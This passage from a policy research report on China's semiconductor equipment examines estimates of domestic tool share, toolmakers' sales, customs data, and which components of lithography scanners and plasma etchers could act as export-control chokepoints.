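Estimates for the whole market are harder to reconcile. The broker Bernstein puts the local share at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026, according to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. Li and Gao's *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, gave 25 per cent for 2024 and 35 per cent for 2025. In 2023, Tsai and Hsiao's *China doubles localization rate for chipmaking equipment, reportedly over 40%*, in the same paper, had cited a Korean report of more than 40 per cent. The House Select Committee's figure for 2023 was 14 per cent. Early in 2025, TrendForce's *China's Semiconductor Equipment Industry Booming, Self-Sufficiency to Reach 50% by 2025?* relayed forecasts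 of 50 per cent by the end of that year.

The estimates that China supplied 14 per cent and 40 per cent of its own tools in 2023 are so far apart that they must measure different things. Some may be shares of machines sold and others shares of money spent, and these can differ widely. In 2024, 59 per cent of the lithography machines ASML sold went to China, but China provided only 36 per cent of ASML's revenue, because the EUV scanners that ASML sells elsewhere cost so much more. Chinese toolmakers mostly sell the cheaper kinds of machine, so China would look more self-sufficient if measured by machines sold than by money spent.

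An analyst also has to decide what to count as the market. A rate for tools bought this year will be higher than a rate for all the tools in Chinese fabs, most of which arrived when domestic suppliers had less to offer. Including packaging and test equipment, in which Chinese companies are stronger, would raise the rate. Including the fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own in China would probably lower it, since those companies have less reason to buy Chinese tools. Price cuts also affect a rate measured in money. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers seemed to be undercutting one another (*China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*). A machine sold at half price adds only half as much to such a rate, even though it still puts one more Chinese machine in a fab.

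Yole's figures and Bernstein's are probably compatible. Lithography is one of the largest segments of the market, and its rate of below 5 per cent pulls down the average. Unless Yole's highest rates are far above 30 per cent, the overall figure should be in the twenties, close to Bernstein's. The 40 and 50 per cent figures look too high for the whole market by value, though they may be right for a few kinds of tool or for older fabs.

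Even a reliable figure for Chinese suppliers' share of one kind of tool combines easy jobs with hard ones. Yole reports that domestic suppliers are gaining in mature and specialised production while imports dominate at the leading edge. A 30 per cent share in deposition could mean that half the new tools in a 28 nm fab are Chinese but almost none in a 7 nm fab, which is the one that matters for finding chokepoints.

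### The toolmakers' own accounts

The Select Committee obtained sales records from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. It found that the five companies earned $38 billion in revenue from China in their 2024 fiscal years, up 66 per cent from 2022. China accounted for 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue in 2024, and state-owned companies accounted for 69 per cent of the China revenue. The totals are approximate because the companies' fiscal years end at different times and the committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, but they are more reliable than survey estimates.

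The committee concluded that China depends heavily on the five toolmakers, reasoning that it would build the equipment or buy it elsewhere if it could. This argument is sound for an immersion scanner but weaker for an etcher, because a Chinese fab may have a domestic option and prefer the better foreign machine. Timing also inflated the totals. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which let the companies ship orders that Chinese buyers had been waiting for since 2021 and 2022.

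Changes in what Chinese companies buy can be better evidence of dependence than the total amount. They bought 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. When the Dutch government stopped sales of the most advanced models, Chinese orders for an older model still available to most buyers nearly tripled within a year. Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy so quickly if they had expected a good domestic scanner soon.

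Sales also measure only new purchases, while production depends on all the machines already installed. The Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Fabs that have just doubled their stock of scanners would buy fewer whether or not they still depended on ASML, so the lower share alone does not show that China needs ASML less than it did.

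### Customs records

Trade statistics cover every seller, including small ones that committees do not question. *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), by the Washington think tank Silverado, reports that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Japan and the Netherlands sent the most, followed by Singapore and the United States. The American share of these imports fell from 23 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2025. Lithography was the largest category of equipment.

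That import total is larger than Yole's estimate of the entire Chinese market in 2025, $46.7 billion including domestic tools, so the two must cover different goods. Nikkei Asia also analysed Chinese customs data for 2025 and put direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion, while 9 per cent of Silverado's total would be $4.6 billion. The most likely reason is that the two analyses added up different tariff codes. Import figures from two sources are comparable only if they count the same codes.

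Customs officers record where a machine came from, so one that an American company makes in Singapore counts as an import from Singapore. Nikkei found that China's direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to their lowest level since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose 17 per cent to $5.7 billion, and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Shi attributed the rise mainly to American companies' new factories. Lam is expanding in Malaysia, and KLA and Applied Materials manufacture in Singapore.

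The three American companies earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years, more than nine times the value of the direct shipments. Adding all shipments from Singapore and Malaysia raises the customs total to only about $11 billion. Service contracts, shipments from other countries and mismatched fiscal years could each explain part of the remaining $8 billion. An official who relied on the customs figure for direct American shipments would badly underestimate what American companies could withhold.

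Customs data are of little use for tracking components. Heading 8486 of the international tariff system has separate lines for machines that make wafers, chips and flat-panel displays, but only one for the parts and accessories of all these machines. A precisely drilled plate that spreads gas over a wafer can therefore fall under the same line as a plain metal bracket. Vacuum pumps come under a general heading for pumps, along with those that food packers and laboratories use. If a factory in Malaysia builds a generator into an etcher and ships the etcher to China, the data show an etcher from Malaysia and don't list the generator separately.

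### Counting components

A Chinese etcher counts as wholly Chinese in all the figures on tool sales, wherever its components were made. The Select Committee says toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. In Nikkei, former CIA analyst Alex Rubin compared the situation to that of the C919, an airliner that China assembles from American and European parts.

Rising localisation can increase China's dependence on foreign components. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign components make up 40 per cent of the price of a Chinese tool. If Chinese tools grow from 10 to 30 per cent of a domestic market that stays the same size, the foreign components in them grow from 4 to 12 per cent of that market. China would then be buying fewer foreign machines but three times as many foreign parts, unless its toolmakers had replaced those parts with domestic ones. Sales figures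 for finished tools don't show whether toolmakers have done so.

Yole Group's *Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems Market Monitor* tracks more than 200 component suppliers and values their sales at about $55 billion a year. Yole sells its data on individual suppliers' market shares to the industry. TechInsights has a rival database, and its *Semiconductor Critical Subsystems and Components Market* lists the categories covered, including gas flow controllers, vacuum valves, radio-frequency power supplies, lithography optics and electrostatic chucks, the plates that hold a wafer in place with an electric charge. Only a handful of summaries are public, and several of them are years old.

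The most informative summary is *Are You Part of a Healthy, Competitive Supply Chain?* (2020), an article for the toolmakers' trade association SEMI that used data from VLSI Research. It examined 39 kinds of component, each with yearly sales above $50 million. On average, the leading supplier had more than half the market, and shares dropped quickly after the first or second company. In one market worth more than $250 million a year, the leader had 80 per cent and the next company 8 per cent. The article warned that such a runner-up may be too small to replace the leader's supply, sell a worse product, or not want to expand a minor line of business.

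This is good evidence that component markets are often concentrated enough to contain chokepoints, but it does not identify a specific one. VLSI Research withheld the name of the product with the 80 per cent supplier, and the averages do not show the suppliers' nationalities, so we cannot tell from them which governments would have to act.

Vacuum equipment is the best-documented kind of component. According to West, in *European Suppliers Dominate Vacuum Subsystems Market*, the industry bought almost $2.7 billion worth of pumps, gauges and valves in 2020. European companies supplied more than 60 per cent, with three of them, Edwards, Pfeiffer and VAT, supplying 55 per cent. Japanese companies supplied 22 per cent. A joint ban on vacuum equipment by Japan and the United States, which may be the largest suppliers of components overall, would therefore have left Chinese toolmakers free to buy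 from the companies that made most of it. The most important governments for controlling this equipment are European, including those of Britain, where Edwards is based, and Switzerland, where VAT is based. West also noted that European suppliers had moved much of their manufacturing to Southeast Asia and South Korea, so the problem of origin and ownership also arises among component suppliers.

According to West, attempts to find local suppliers of vacuum equipment in China, South Korea and Taiwan had been "largely unsuccessful" as of 2021. The United States has since restricted components, which has given Chinese toolmakers far more reason to look for local suppliers.

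Public data show which companies lead in radio-frequency power, but not their market shares. SEMI's *Top 10 Critical Subsystems Suppliers 2020* reports that sales of radio-frequency generators and their matching circuits grew 52 per cent in 2020, against 18 per cent for components in general, and that the American companies MKS Instruments and Advanced Energy and the Swiss company Comet benefited. This is not enough to calculate what the worked example in the previous section needed, which was each generator maker's output, how many generators China uses and how many it has in storage.

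There are even fewer public figures for gas control. Yole Group's *Exploring semiconductor equipment during a geopolitically charged era* mentions that sales of vacuum, power and gas equipment fell by 20 to 30 per cent in a memory-chip slump, and that Chinese component makers suffered much less. This shows that the Chinese companies had customers of their own, but it is weak evidence that their products were as good as their competitors', because a Chinese toolmaker with growing orders will buy more domestic valves in a slump whether or not they match the Japanese ones.

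Yole estimates that optics, the largest category, made up about 30 per cent of the $6.4 billion of subsystems sold in the first quarter of 2026. ASML told investors in its annual report that Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts, and that it would effectively have to cease business if it lost Zeiss for long. A disclosure like this can be more informative than a table of market shares because it covers both the lack of other suppliers and the consequence of losing this one.

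A government could buy the commercial databases and learn much more than the public knows about who sells what, but the categories would still be too broad for some purposes. For example, "radio-frequency power supplies" covers generators for both old etchers and the newest ones, and the model that a leading-edge etcher needs might come from one company with a small share of the category. To find that company, an analyst has to know the etcher's technical requirements for a generator.

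## Engineering analysis of the tools

Engineers work out which generator a leading-edge etcher needs by studying the machine rather than the market. They usually list the jobs a machine has to do, such as making light, aiming it and holding the wafer still, and match each job to the component that does it. They then ask which part of the machine's performance each component determines, who can make a good enough one, and why other companies can't.

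Starting from the job a component does matters because a completely different component might do the same job. ASML's EUV scanners make their light by firing a laser at tin, but researchers at Tsinghua University want to make the same light with a particle accelerator, which would need no such laser. An analyst who judged China's prospects only by its lasers would miss this possibility. The accelerator ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* calls the idea an academic project, so it is worth watching but is not a substitute.

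Pan (2022), in the Chinese broker's report *半导体设备零部件*, estimates that components make up about 90 per cent of toolmakers' production costs and about half the price of a tool. The rest of the price mostly covers research, overheads and profit. Cost shares for individual components are much harder to find, and the few given below are rough estimates from brokers and market research firms.

### Inside a lithography scanner

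The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly:

$$\text{feature size} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the photoresist, the mask and the fab's skill, and it can't go below 0.25 for densely packed lines.

With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion DUV scanner (193 nm, NA 1.35) can print features as small as about 43 nm. The water in the scanner raises the NA, which can't exceed 1 in air. A standard EUV scanner (13.5 nm, NA 0.33) reaches about 12 nm, and the newest model, with an NA of 0.55, reaches about 7 nm. To print features smaller than about 43 nm, a fab with immersion scanners has to split the pattern over several exposures and align each one with the last. Chinese fabs make 7 nm chips this way, so they depend heavily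 on how accurately the scanner positions the wafer.

**The light source** largely determines how many wafers an hour the scanner can expose. In an EUV scanner, a generator shoots droplets of tin, each about a quarter the width of a human hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma. The laser must hit a new droplet every 20 microseconds. The source also has to keep tin off the mirror that collects the light, since even a thin coating would dim the light.

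Two companies make the light source, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Trumpf of Germany makes the drive laser, which uses a chain of amplifiers to boost a weak starting pulse to the necessary power. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the rest. Cymer's role is consistent with McGuire's claim that ASML's advanced tools rely on components that only American companies make.

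The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that Chinese engineers can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its EUV light source before settling on tin, because they already know which approach worked. A team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics is developing a source, and China's prototype EUV scanner reportedly produces some light but no working chips. Producing some light is weak evidence of how large the gap is, because even a source that runs for only a minute can do it, while a scanner needs one that runs at full power for months.

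Immersion scanners use a simpler light source. An electric discharge passes through a pressurised gas containing argon and fluorine, forming short-lived molecules that give off 193 nm light as they break apart. The light must have an extremely narrow range of wavelengths, because a lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts and a wider range would blur the image. Both Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make these lasers, so the United States could not cut off the supply alone.

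SMEE built a prototype dry (non-immersion) 193 nm scanner in 2011, and the AI Futures Project found no commercial sales since. If the scanner's laser was Chinese, China has had a working light source at the right wavelength for 15 years, and the gap is in power, spectral purity or reliability. If SMEE imported the laser, the prototype is not evidence about Chinese light sources.

**The optics** consist of an illuminator, which spreads light evenly over the mask, and projection optics, which shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer. Together they determine how sharp the image is and how much of the light reaches the wafer. Immersion scanners use lenses, some made from rare crystals. EUV scanners have to use mirrors in a vacuum because glass and even air absorb EUV light.

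An EUV mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, and still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. The light bounces about ten times on its way to the wafer, counting the mask:

$$0.70^{10} \approx 2.8\% \qquad\qquad 0.65^{10} \approx 1.3\%$$

If a Chinese supplier made mirrors that reflected 65 per cent of the light, less than half as much light would reach the wafer, even though the mirrors would look nearly as good on a data sheet. The scanner would need a light source twice as powerful to work at the same speed.

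McGuire says the mirrors in an EUV scanner must be so smooth that if one were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for the newest EUV scanner has about 65,000 parts, takes a year to make, and took 25 years to develop with ASML. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the system works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of the subsidiary. Nikon makes its own lenses, so immersion optics have a Japanese source as well as a German one.

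观研天下, a Chinese seller of market reports, estimates that optical parts, including lasers, make up 55 per cent of the cost of the tools that use them. It doesn't separate scanners from measuring tools, so the figure is only weak evidence that optics are the most expensive part of a scanner. China's leading optics group is a state research institute in Changchun. The AI Futures Project notes that many Chinese scanner suppliers grew out of universities and state laboratories, while Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders when they started working on EUV.

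**The wafer stage** carries the wafer under the light. The mask and wafer move in sync during each exposure. The mask usually moves four times as fast because the optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size. On the newest EUV scanner, the stage positions the wafer to within a nanometre and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. Nikkei Asia names the Dutch company VDL as the key supplier.

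A faster stage exposes more wafers per hour, and a more accurate one lines up each layer better with the layer below. Combining speed with accuracy is difficult because rapid acceleration causes vibration. An EUV stage works in a vacuum, so it has to float on magnets instead of a cushion of air. An immersion stage must move quickly back and forth under a film of water without trapping bubbles or leaving drops behind.

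**Measurement** keeps the stage accurately positioned. Sensors find marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the wafer's surface, while other instruments track the stage by counting waves of light. ASML builds much of this equipment itself. The American company Zygo is known for instruments of this kind, and Yole Group's *Critical subsystems suppliers are the superstars of the semiconductor supply chain* lists it among the industry's main suppliers.

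There is little public evidence about Chinese stages and sensors. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concludes that recent Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the lithography gap, but that conclusion is about whole scanners. The AI Futures Project expects China to mass-produce 7 nm chips with its own immersion scanners in the mid-2030s and 5 nm chips with its own EUV scanners towards 2040. It bases this forecast mainly on the assumption that China will take about as long as ASML did, and it lists the state of Chinese component development as an open question.

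A list of parts also leaves out the work of combining them. ASML's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the people who build the light source often know nothing about the optics. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker described seeing an SMEE scanner that a customer had owned for a year and still couldn't get to work properly. The story is second-hand, and the fault could have been a bad component or the way SMEE combined good ones.

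*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues that ASML's main protection is its control of the scanner's specification and of the data from installed scanners, which it uses to improve the next model. The main evidence is that Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, even though the essay rates them as highly as ASML's. If this is right, a Chinese toolmaker could fail even if it got every component.

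The Nikon example is less convincing for China than it looks, because fabs elsewhere can choose ASML, while a Chinese fab without access to ASML might accept a scanner that nobody else would buy. But the essay is probably right that components are only part of the problem, especially for scanners.

### Inside a plasma etcher

A plasma etcher is a sealed chamber with a wafer at the bottom. Minsheng Securities (2022), another Chinese broker, lists the gas, power and vacuum equipment, as well as instruments around the chamber that monitor conditions such as pressure. Chinese companies already make good etchers, so components account for more of what they still lack in etchers than in scanners.

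**The radio-frequency generator** produces an electric field that reverses millions of times a second and turns gas into plasma by tearing electrons off its atoms. Etchers often have a second generator that pulls charged atoms, or ions, down onto the wafer. Together, the generators control how fast, straight and evenly the etcher cuts.

Zhu and Zhang (2024) say in *半导体射频电源专题* that most generators for chipmaking run at 2 to 60 megahertz, and that the hard parts are stability, precise control and matching the generator to the plasma. Precision matters for memory chips, for example, because some need holes 70 times as deep as they are wide. A hole 100 nanometres across would be 7 micrometres deep. Ions have to reach the bottom without hitting the sides, and the generator helps by switching between power levels in rapid pulses.

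**The matching network** sits between the generator and the chamber. Electrical power reflects off a mismatch much as light reflects off a window. For a simple load, the share that bounces back is:

$$\left(\frac{Z_L - Z_0}{Z_L + Z_0}\right)^2$$

Z₀ is the impedance, or resistance to alternating current, that the generator is designed for, normally 50 ohms. Z_L is the impedance of the plasma. If Z_L is 5 ohms, about 67 per cent of the power is reflected back to the generator. The matching network adds adjustable capacitors and coils so that the total load on the generator is 50 ohms. Because the plasma's impedance jumps when the gas ignites or the power changes, the network has to retune quickly each time.

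Most generators in China are still foreign. The main suppliers are MKS and Advanced Energy of the United States, Trumpf's German subsidiary Hüttinger, and Daihen of Japan. These and a few other foreign companies had almost 88 per cent of the mainland Chinese market in 2024, according to *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report of the leading Chinese maker, Shenzhen CSL Vacuum Science and Technology. Chinese companies had less than 7 per cent in 2023, according to CSL's draft share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025). Both figures come from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

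CSL supplies NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, and says one of its product lines can support 7 to 14 nm chips. It says the products it makes in volume match the leaders' second-newest generation. A newer line, meant for 5 nm and below, was still in prototype testing at the end of 2025. A one-generation gap could mean years of delay, since Advanced Energy took 15 years to go from its third generation to its fifth. But CSL released three generations in its first 12 years, so it may be catching up.

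CSL says its generators respond to a change of power in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 30 milliseconds for foreign ones, but a faster response alone doesn't show that its generators are better overall. CSL also tells investors that it trails the industry leaders and has no foreign toolmakers as customers, and these admissions are probably more reliable than its performance claims. Its research budget was about $11 million in 2025, while MKS spent an average of $286 million a year over three years, though MKS makes many other products.

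Even the size of this market is uncertain. Zhu and Zhang put sales in China, including Taiwan, at $97 million in 2022. In 2024 CSL sold roughly $47 million of products to Piotech alone. Some of those were imported parts that CSL resells. But even if only half were its own generators, a Chinese suppliers' share below 12 per cent implies a mainland market of about $200 million. Either demand doubled in two years or the earlier estimate was too low. Such figures are a poor basis for calculating the generator's share of an etcher's cost.

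CSL itself buys some electronic parts abroad. Its matching networks rely on vacuum capacitors, which small motors adjust to retune the circuit. CSL has used some Chinese capacitors since 2021 and is testing a design with only Chinese electronics. It is also designing a network that uses electronic switches instead of vacuum capacitors. If that works, export controls on the capacitors would lose much of their effect, even if no Chinese company ever made a good vacuum capacitor.

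**The electrostatic chuck** is a ceramic plate that holds the wafer flat with charged electrodes inside it. Clamps would cover part of the wafer's surface and shed particles. The chuck also controls temperature, usually by passing helium behind the wafer to carry away heat. Chemical reactions run faster where the wafer is warmer, so uneven temperatures cause some chips to be etched too deeply.

The ceramic is difficult to make because it must be pure, flat and uniform, have electrodes sealed inside, and survive repeated heating and high voltage. Japanese ceramics companies such as Kyocera and NGK Insulators make these chucks. In 2024, Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China’s semiconductor supply chain* found that chucks suitable for the most advanced processes were hard to get from Chinese suppliers. Jiangsu Xianfeng Precision Technology, which makes other parts for NAURA and AMEC, is now trying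 to enter the business.

**Vacuum pumps and valves** determine the pressure, together with the gas supply. In a steady state:

$$\text{pressure} = \frac{\text{gas flow}}{\text{pumping speed}}$$

If the pump slows by 2 per cent and nothing else changes, the pressure rises by about 2 per cent. A valve in front of the pump corrects such changes by opening or closing slightly. An etcher usually has two kinds of pump. A dry pump removes most of the air without using oil, which could contaminate the wafer. A turbomolecular pump then knocks out the remaining molecules with blades spinning tens of thousands of times a minute. Both have to withstand corrosive gases and powdery waste for months.

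The leading pump makers are Edwards, Pfeiffer and Japan's Ebara, and VAT leads in valves. CSL resells Japanese and German pumps to its Chinese customers, which suggests that these customers still prefer imports. Yole expected Chinese pump makers to start competing on price soon.

The gap between Chinese and foreign valves depends on the type of valve. Chinese companies were already undercutting foreign ones on isolation valves, which open and close a line. But Yole found few Chinese transfer valves, the doors through which wafers enter and leave the chamber, that were good enough for the most advanced processes. Transfer valves open for every wafer, and each movement can shake loose a particle that ruins a chip.

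**Mass flow controllers** control how much of each gas enters the chamber. A typical one warms a small stream of gas, calculates the flow from how much heat the gas carries away, and adjusts a valve. If the controller drifts, the chemistry in the chamber changes, and so do the shape and depth of the cut. Horiba of Japan and MKS are leading makers. 观研天下 estimates that gas flow meters, pressure gauges and other instruments together make up only 1 to 3 per cent of a tool's cost.

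According to Pan, Chinese companies supplied 1 to 5 per cent of flow controllers in 2022, the same range as for radio-frequency generators. In 2024, Yole still found few Chinese controllers for the most advanced processes. CSL resells two Japanese brands and has made the first samples of its own flow sensor chip, but these are still far from a controller that a fab would trust.

**Chamber parts** include the metal walls, protective liners, the drilled plate that spreads the gas, and the ring around the wafer's edge. They shape the flow of gas and plasma, and a worn or badly finished part sheds particles. Plasma containing fluorine eats away ordinary metal, so suppliers coat many surfaces with tough ceramics such as yttrium oxide. Machining the metal is fairly easy, but making a dense coating that doesn't flake is much harder.

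Chinese suppliers are strongest here. *深度受益半导体设备多腔化趋势，加热盘业务放量在即* (2026), a broker's note recommending Xianfeng's shares, says the company is one of the few in China making key parts in volume for etch and deposition tools at 7 nm and below. It also estimates that chambers, wafer-transfer modules and other core parts make up about 59 per cent of these tools' value. That is more than Pan's figure of about half for all components, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of parts or value.

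Across all these subsystems, Yole estimated that Chinese suppliers would meet 13.5 per cent of the needs of Chinese toolmakers and fabs in 2024, worth $391 million. TrendForce reported that AMEC's chairman put the Chinese share of components in the company's etchers at 60 per cent. The two figures could both be right, because AMEC may have counted every part, including brackets and liners, while Yole's figure covers specialised subsystems. An etcher can be mostly Chinese by number of parts even if its generator, chuck and flow controllers are all imported.

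### Parts made for one tool and parts with other buyers

Some of these components have no use outside chipmaking. Zeiss makes its scanner optics for a single customer, so any other order would stand out. A wafer stage from VDL or a chuck made to fit one model of etcher is nearly as easy to recognise. Officials can describe such a part by the tool it fits, and the few companies that make it usually know where it ends up.

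Vacuum pumps are at the other extreme because they have many buyers outside chipmaking. An exporter can't always tell a toolmaker's order from any other, and may not check closely. SEMI noted that some dominant suppliers belong to conglomerates that earn only a small part of their revenue from chipmaking.

Many components fall between general-purpose products and those made only for chipmaking. CSL sells generators to makers of solar cells, display panels and optical coatings as well as to makers of chip tools. Trumpf makes lasers for cutting sheet metal, but it also makes drive lasers built to hit tin droplets, which are not used for cutting metal. For products like these, it usually makes sense to base controls on a level of performance that only chipmaking needs. For a generator, that might be how fast and how precisely it switches between power levels. A limit on total power would cover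 generators for coating machines and could miss a small generator for a leading-edge etcher.

Selling to other industries also helps Chinese suppliers learn. A company can start with generators for solar manufacturing, where customers tolerate some drift, and then move up to generators for etchers. EUV mirrors have no such easier market to start in. This may be one reason Chinese companies have progressed further with generators than with scanner optics, although the optics would be harder to make anyway.

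### What value-add means

In economics, "value-add", the term in CSET's recommendation, normally means the share of a product's final monetary value that one stage of production contributes. Khan and colleagues used it that way for the whole chip industry and found that chip design software contributed only 1.5 per cent of a chip's value. Nobody can design an advanced chip without that software, so the figure is a poor guide to what a ban would do.

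For export controls, a more useful measure is how much worse the tool performs with the best available substitute for the component. Fab operators care about how many good chips they make, which depends on the tool's speed, how often it breaks down and how many chips it spoils. Small differences in the number of chips spoiled can matter enormously, because losses accumulate over the many steps each wafer goes through.

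Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip needs 50 etch steps and that an etcher with a Japanese flow controller spoils 0.1 per cent of chips at each one. A Chinese flow controller lets the gas drift a little more, and the etcher spoils 0.5 per cent:

$$0.999^{50} \approx 95\% \qquad\qquad 0.995^{50} \approx 78\%$$

The fab loses almost a fifth of its good chips because of a part that may account for less than 1 per cent of the tool's cost. Instruments also make up a small share of the estimated cost of real etchers, at 1 to 3 per cent. The best ones are hard to find in China, while Chinese companies already make many of the expensive chamber parts.

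Yole similarly found that foreign suppliers are most secure in subsystems close to where the wafer is processed, and named VAT, Horiba and Inficon. Chamber parts are an exception, since foreign suppliers are less secure there even though the parts sit right next to the wafer. The pattern may apply better to parts that measure or control something than to parts that only have to hold their shape.

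The best evidence of how much value a component adds is probably in the toolmakers' own test results. When a toolmaker approves a second supplier for a pump or a generator, its engineers test the new part against the old one, and fabs run tests too. CSL says that both the toolmaker and the fab must approve a generator, and that they rarely change suppliers afterward because fabs want every machine to be an exact copy of one that works. Officials could ask Lam or Applied Materials for these results and would learn far more from them than from a price list, though an American toolmaker with sales at stake might not present them neutrally.

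Testing one part at a time can still mislead. Imagine a scanner that must place each layer to within 2 nanometres. The stage, the optics and the alignment sensors each add an independent error of 1 nanometre. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 1.7$$

If a Chinese stage with an error of 1.4 replaces the original, the total rises to just under 2.0 and the scanner still passes. The same is true if Chinese optics with an error of 1.4 replace the originals and the original stage stays. With both substitutes, the total is 2.2 and the scanner fails. China could therefore do without either the original stage or the original optics, but not without both, and tests of single parts would have wrongly shown that neither was a chokepoint.

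### The components compared

In the table, "sourced" means a company's own statements, a news report or a market research firm supports the entry. "Judgement" means the entry rests mainly on engineering reasoning or general knowledge of the industry. A sourced entry can still be wrong, particularly where the source is a company selling shares or market data. Yole's assessments date from 2024, and Chinese suppliers have probably improved since.

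| Component | Main suppliers | Buyers outside chipmaking | Gap for the best Chinese product | Basis for suppliers | Basis for gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Cymer (US, owned by ASML) | Almost none | Large | Sourced | Judgement |
| EUV drive laser | Trumpf (Germany) | Only for simpler lasers | Unclear, probably large | Sourced | Judgement |
| Immersion DUV laser | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) | Few | Probably smaller than for EUV | Judgement | Judgement |
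| Scanner optics | Zeiss (Germany), Nikon (Japan) | None for Zeiss's scanner optics | Large | Sourced | Sourced |
| Wafer stage | VDL (Netherlands) | Almost none | Unclear | Sourced | Judgement |
| Scanner measurement | ASML (Netherlands), Zygo (US) | Some | Unclear | Judgement | Judgement |
| Radio-frequency generator and matching network | MKS, Advanced Energy (US), Trumpf (Germany), Daihen (Japan) | Solar, displays, coatings | About one generation | Sourced | Sourced, from the Chinese maker |
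| Electrostatic chuck | Kyocera, NGK Insulators (Japan) | Few | Large for advanced processes | Judgement | Sourced |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (Britain), Pfeiffer (Germany), Ebara (Japan) | Very many | Moderate and shrinking | Sourced | Judgement |
| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Many | Small for isolation valves, large for transfer valves | Sourced | Sourced |
| Mass flow controllers | Horiba (Japan), MKS (US) | Many | Large for advanced processes | Sourced | Sourced |
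| Metal chamber parts | Many, including Xianfeng (China) | None, made to each toolmaker's design | Small | Judgement | Sourced, from a broker |
| Ceramic and coated chamber parts | Mostly Japan and the US | Few | Moderate | Judgement | Judgement |

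## What Chinese companies and officials say they lack

Chinese companies that buy the components know which imports they have tried to replace and which replacements failed, which sales figures and engineering studies may not show. Some of this information appears in Chinese newspapers, stock exchange filings and tender notices, which can cover parts whose markets are too small for research firms to track. But nearly everyone who writes these documents wants something from the reader, such as a subsidy, an investment or a change of policy.

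Chinese leaders discuss the problem openly but vaguely. In September 2020 Xi Jinping told scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. Ben Murphy's *Chokepoints* (CSET, 2022) notes that Chinese policy documents rarely name these technologies or their suppliers. Murphy studied the main exception, a newspaper series from 2018.

### The 35 "stranglehold" technologies

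*Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under China's science ministry, profiled 35 technologies that China had to import because it could not make them well enough or in large enough quantities. Its editor, Liu Yadong, wanted to show that Chinese technology was much further behind than propaganda suggested, according to China Policy's *Don't believe the hype*. That aim would have led him to pick technologies where China was far behind, but he had no product to sell, and the articles named foreign suppliers and specific shortfalls. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) still called the list the most complete and concrete of its kind.

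Few of the entries in the official summary translated in CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) concern chipmaking tools. The first covers the lithography machine. The best Chinese machine on show from the 2011–2015 planning period worked at 90 nanometres, while foreign ones had reached about a dozen. The reporters singled out the two moving stages, which must stay synchronised to within 2 nanometres. Another entry, on ultra-precision polishing, mentions chips among many other uses. A third covers scanning electron microscopes, which chipmakers and many other industries use to examine tiny features. Chinese companies made only 5 to 10 per cent of those that China bought. The photoresist entry concerns a chemical, and mostly discusses resists for display panels.

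No entry covers etchers, deposition tools, or the generators, chucks, valves and flow controllers inside them. Chinese suppliers' share of generators and flow controllers was still tiny four years later, so the omission doesn't show that China could make these parts in 2018. The newspaper probably chose subjects its readers would recognise, which makes the list decent evidence about the technologies on it but almost none about the rest. The list also contains mistakes. The summary places all three makers of transmission electron microscopes in Japan, although one of them, FEI, was American, so an official who relied on that entry would ask the wrong government for help.

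Murphy found two causes that recur in the articles. The first is that many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, put their own profits ahead of industrial policy and bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. The second is that breakthroughs at universities and research institutes often failed to become products. Some entries also describe the difficulty of working out how to make a product from the product itself. Chinese engineers knew which metals went into the alloy for the cutters that resurface railway track, for example, but not the proportions or how to combine them.

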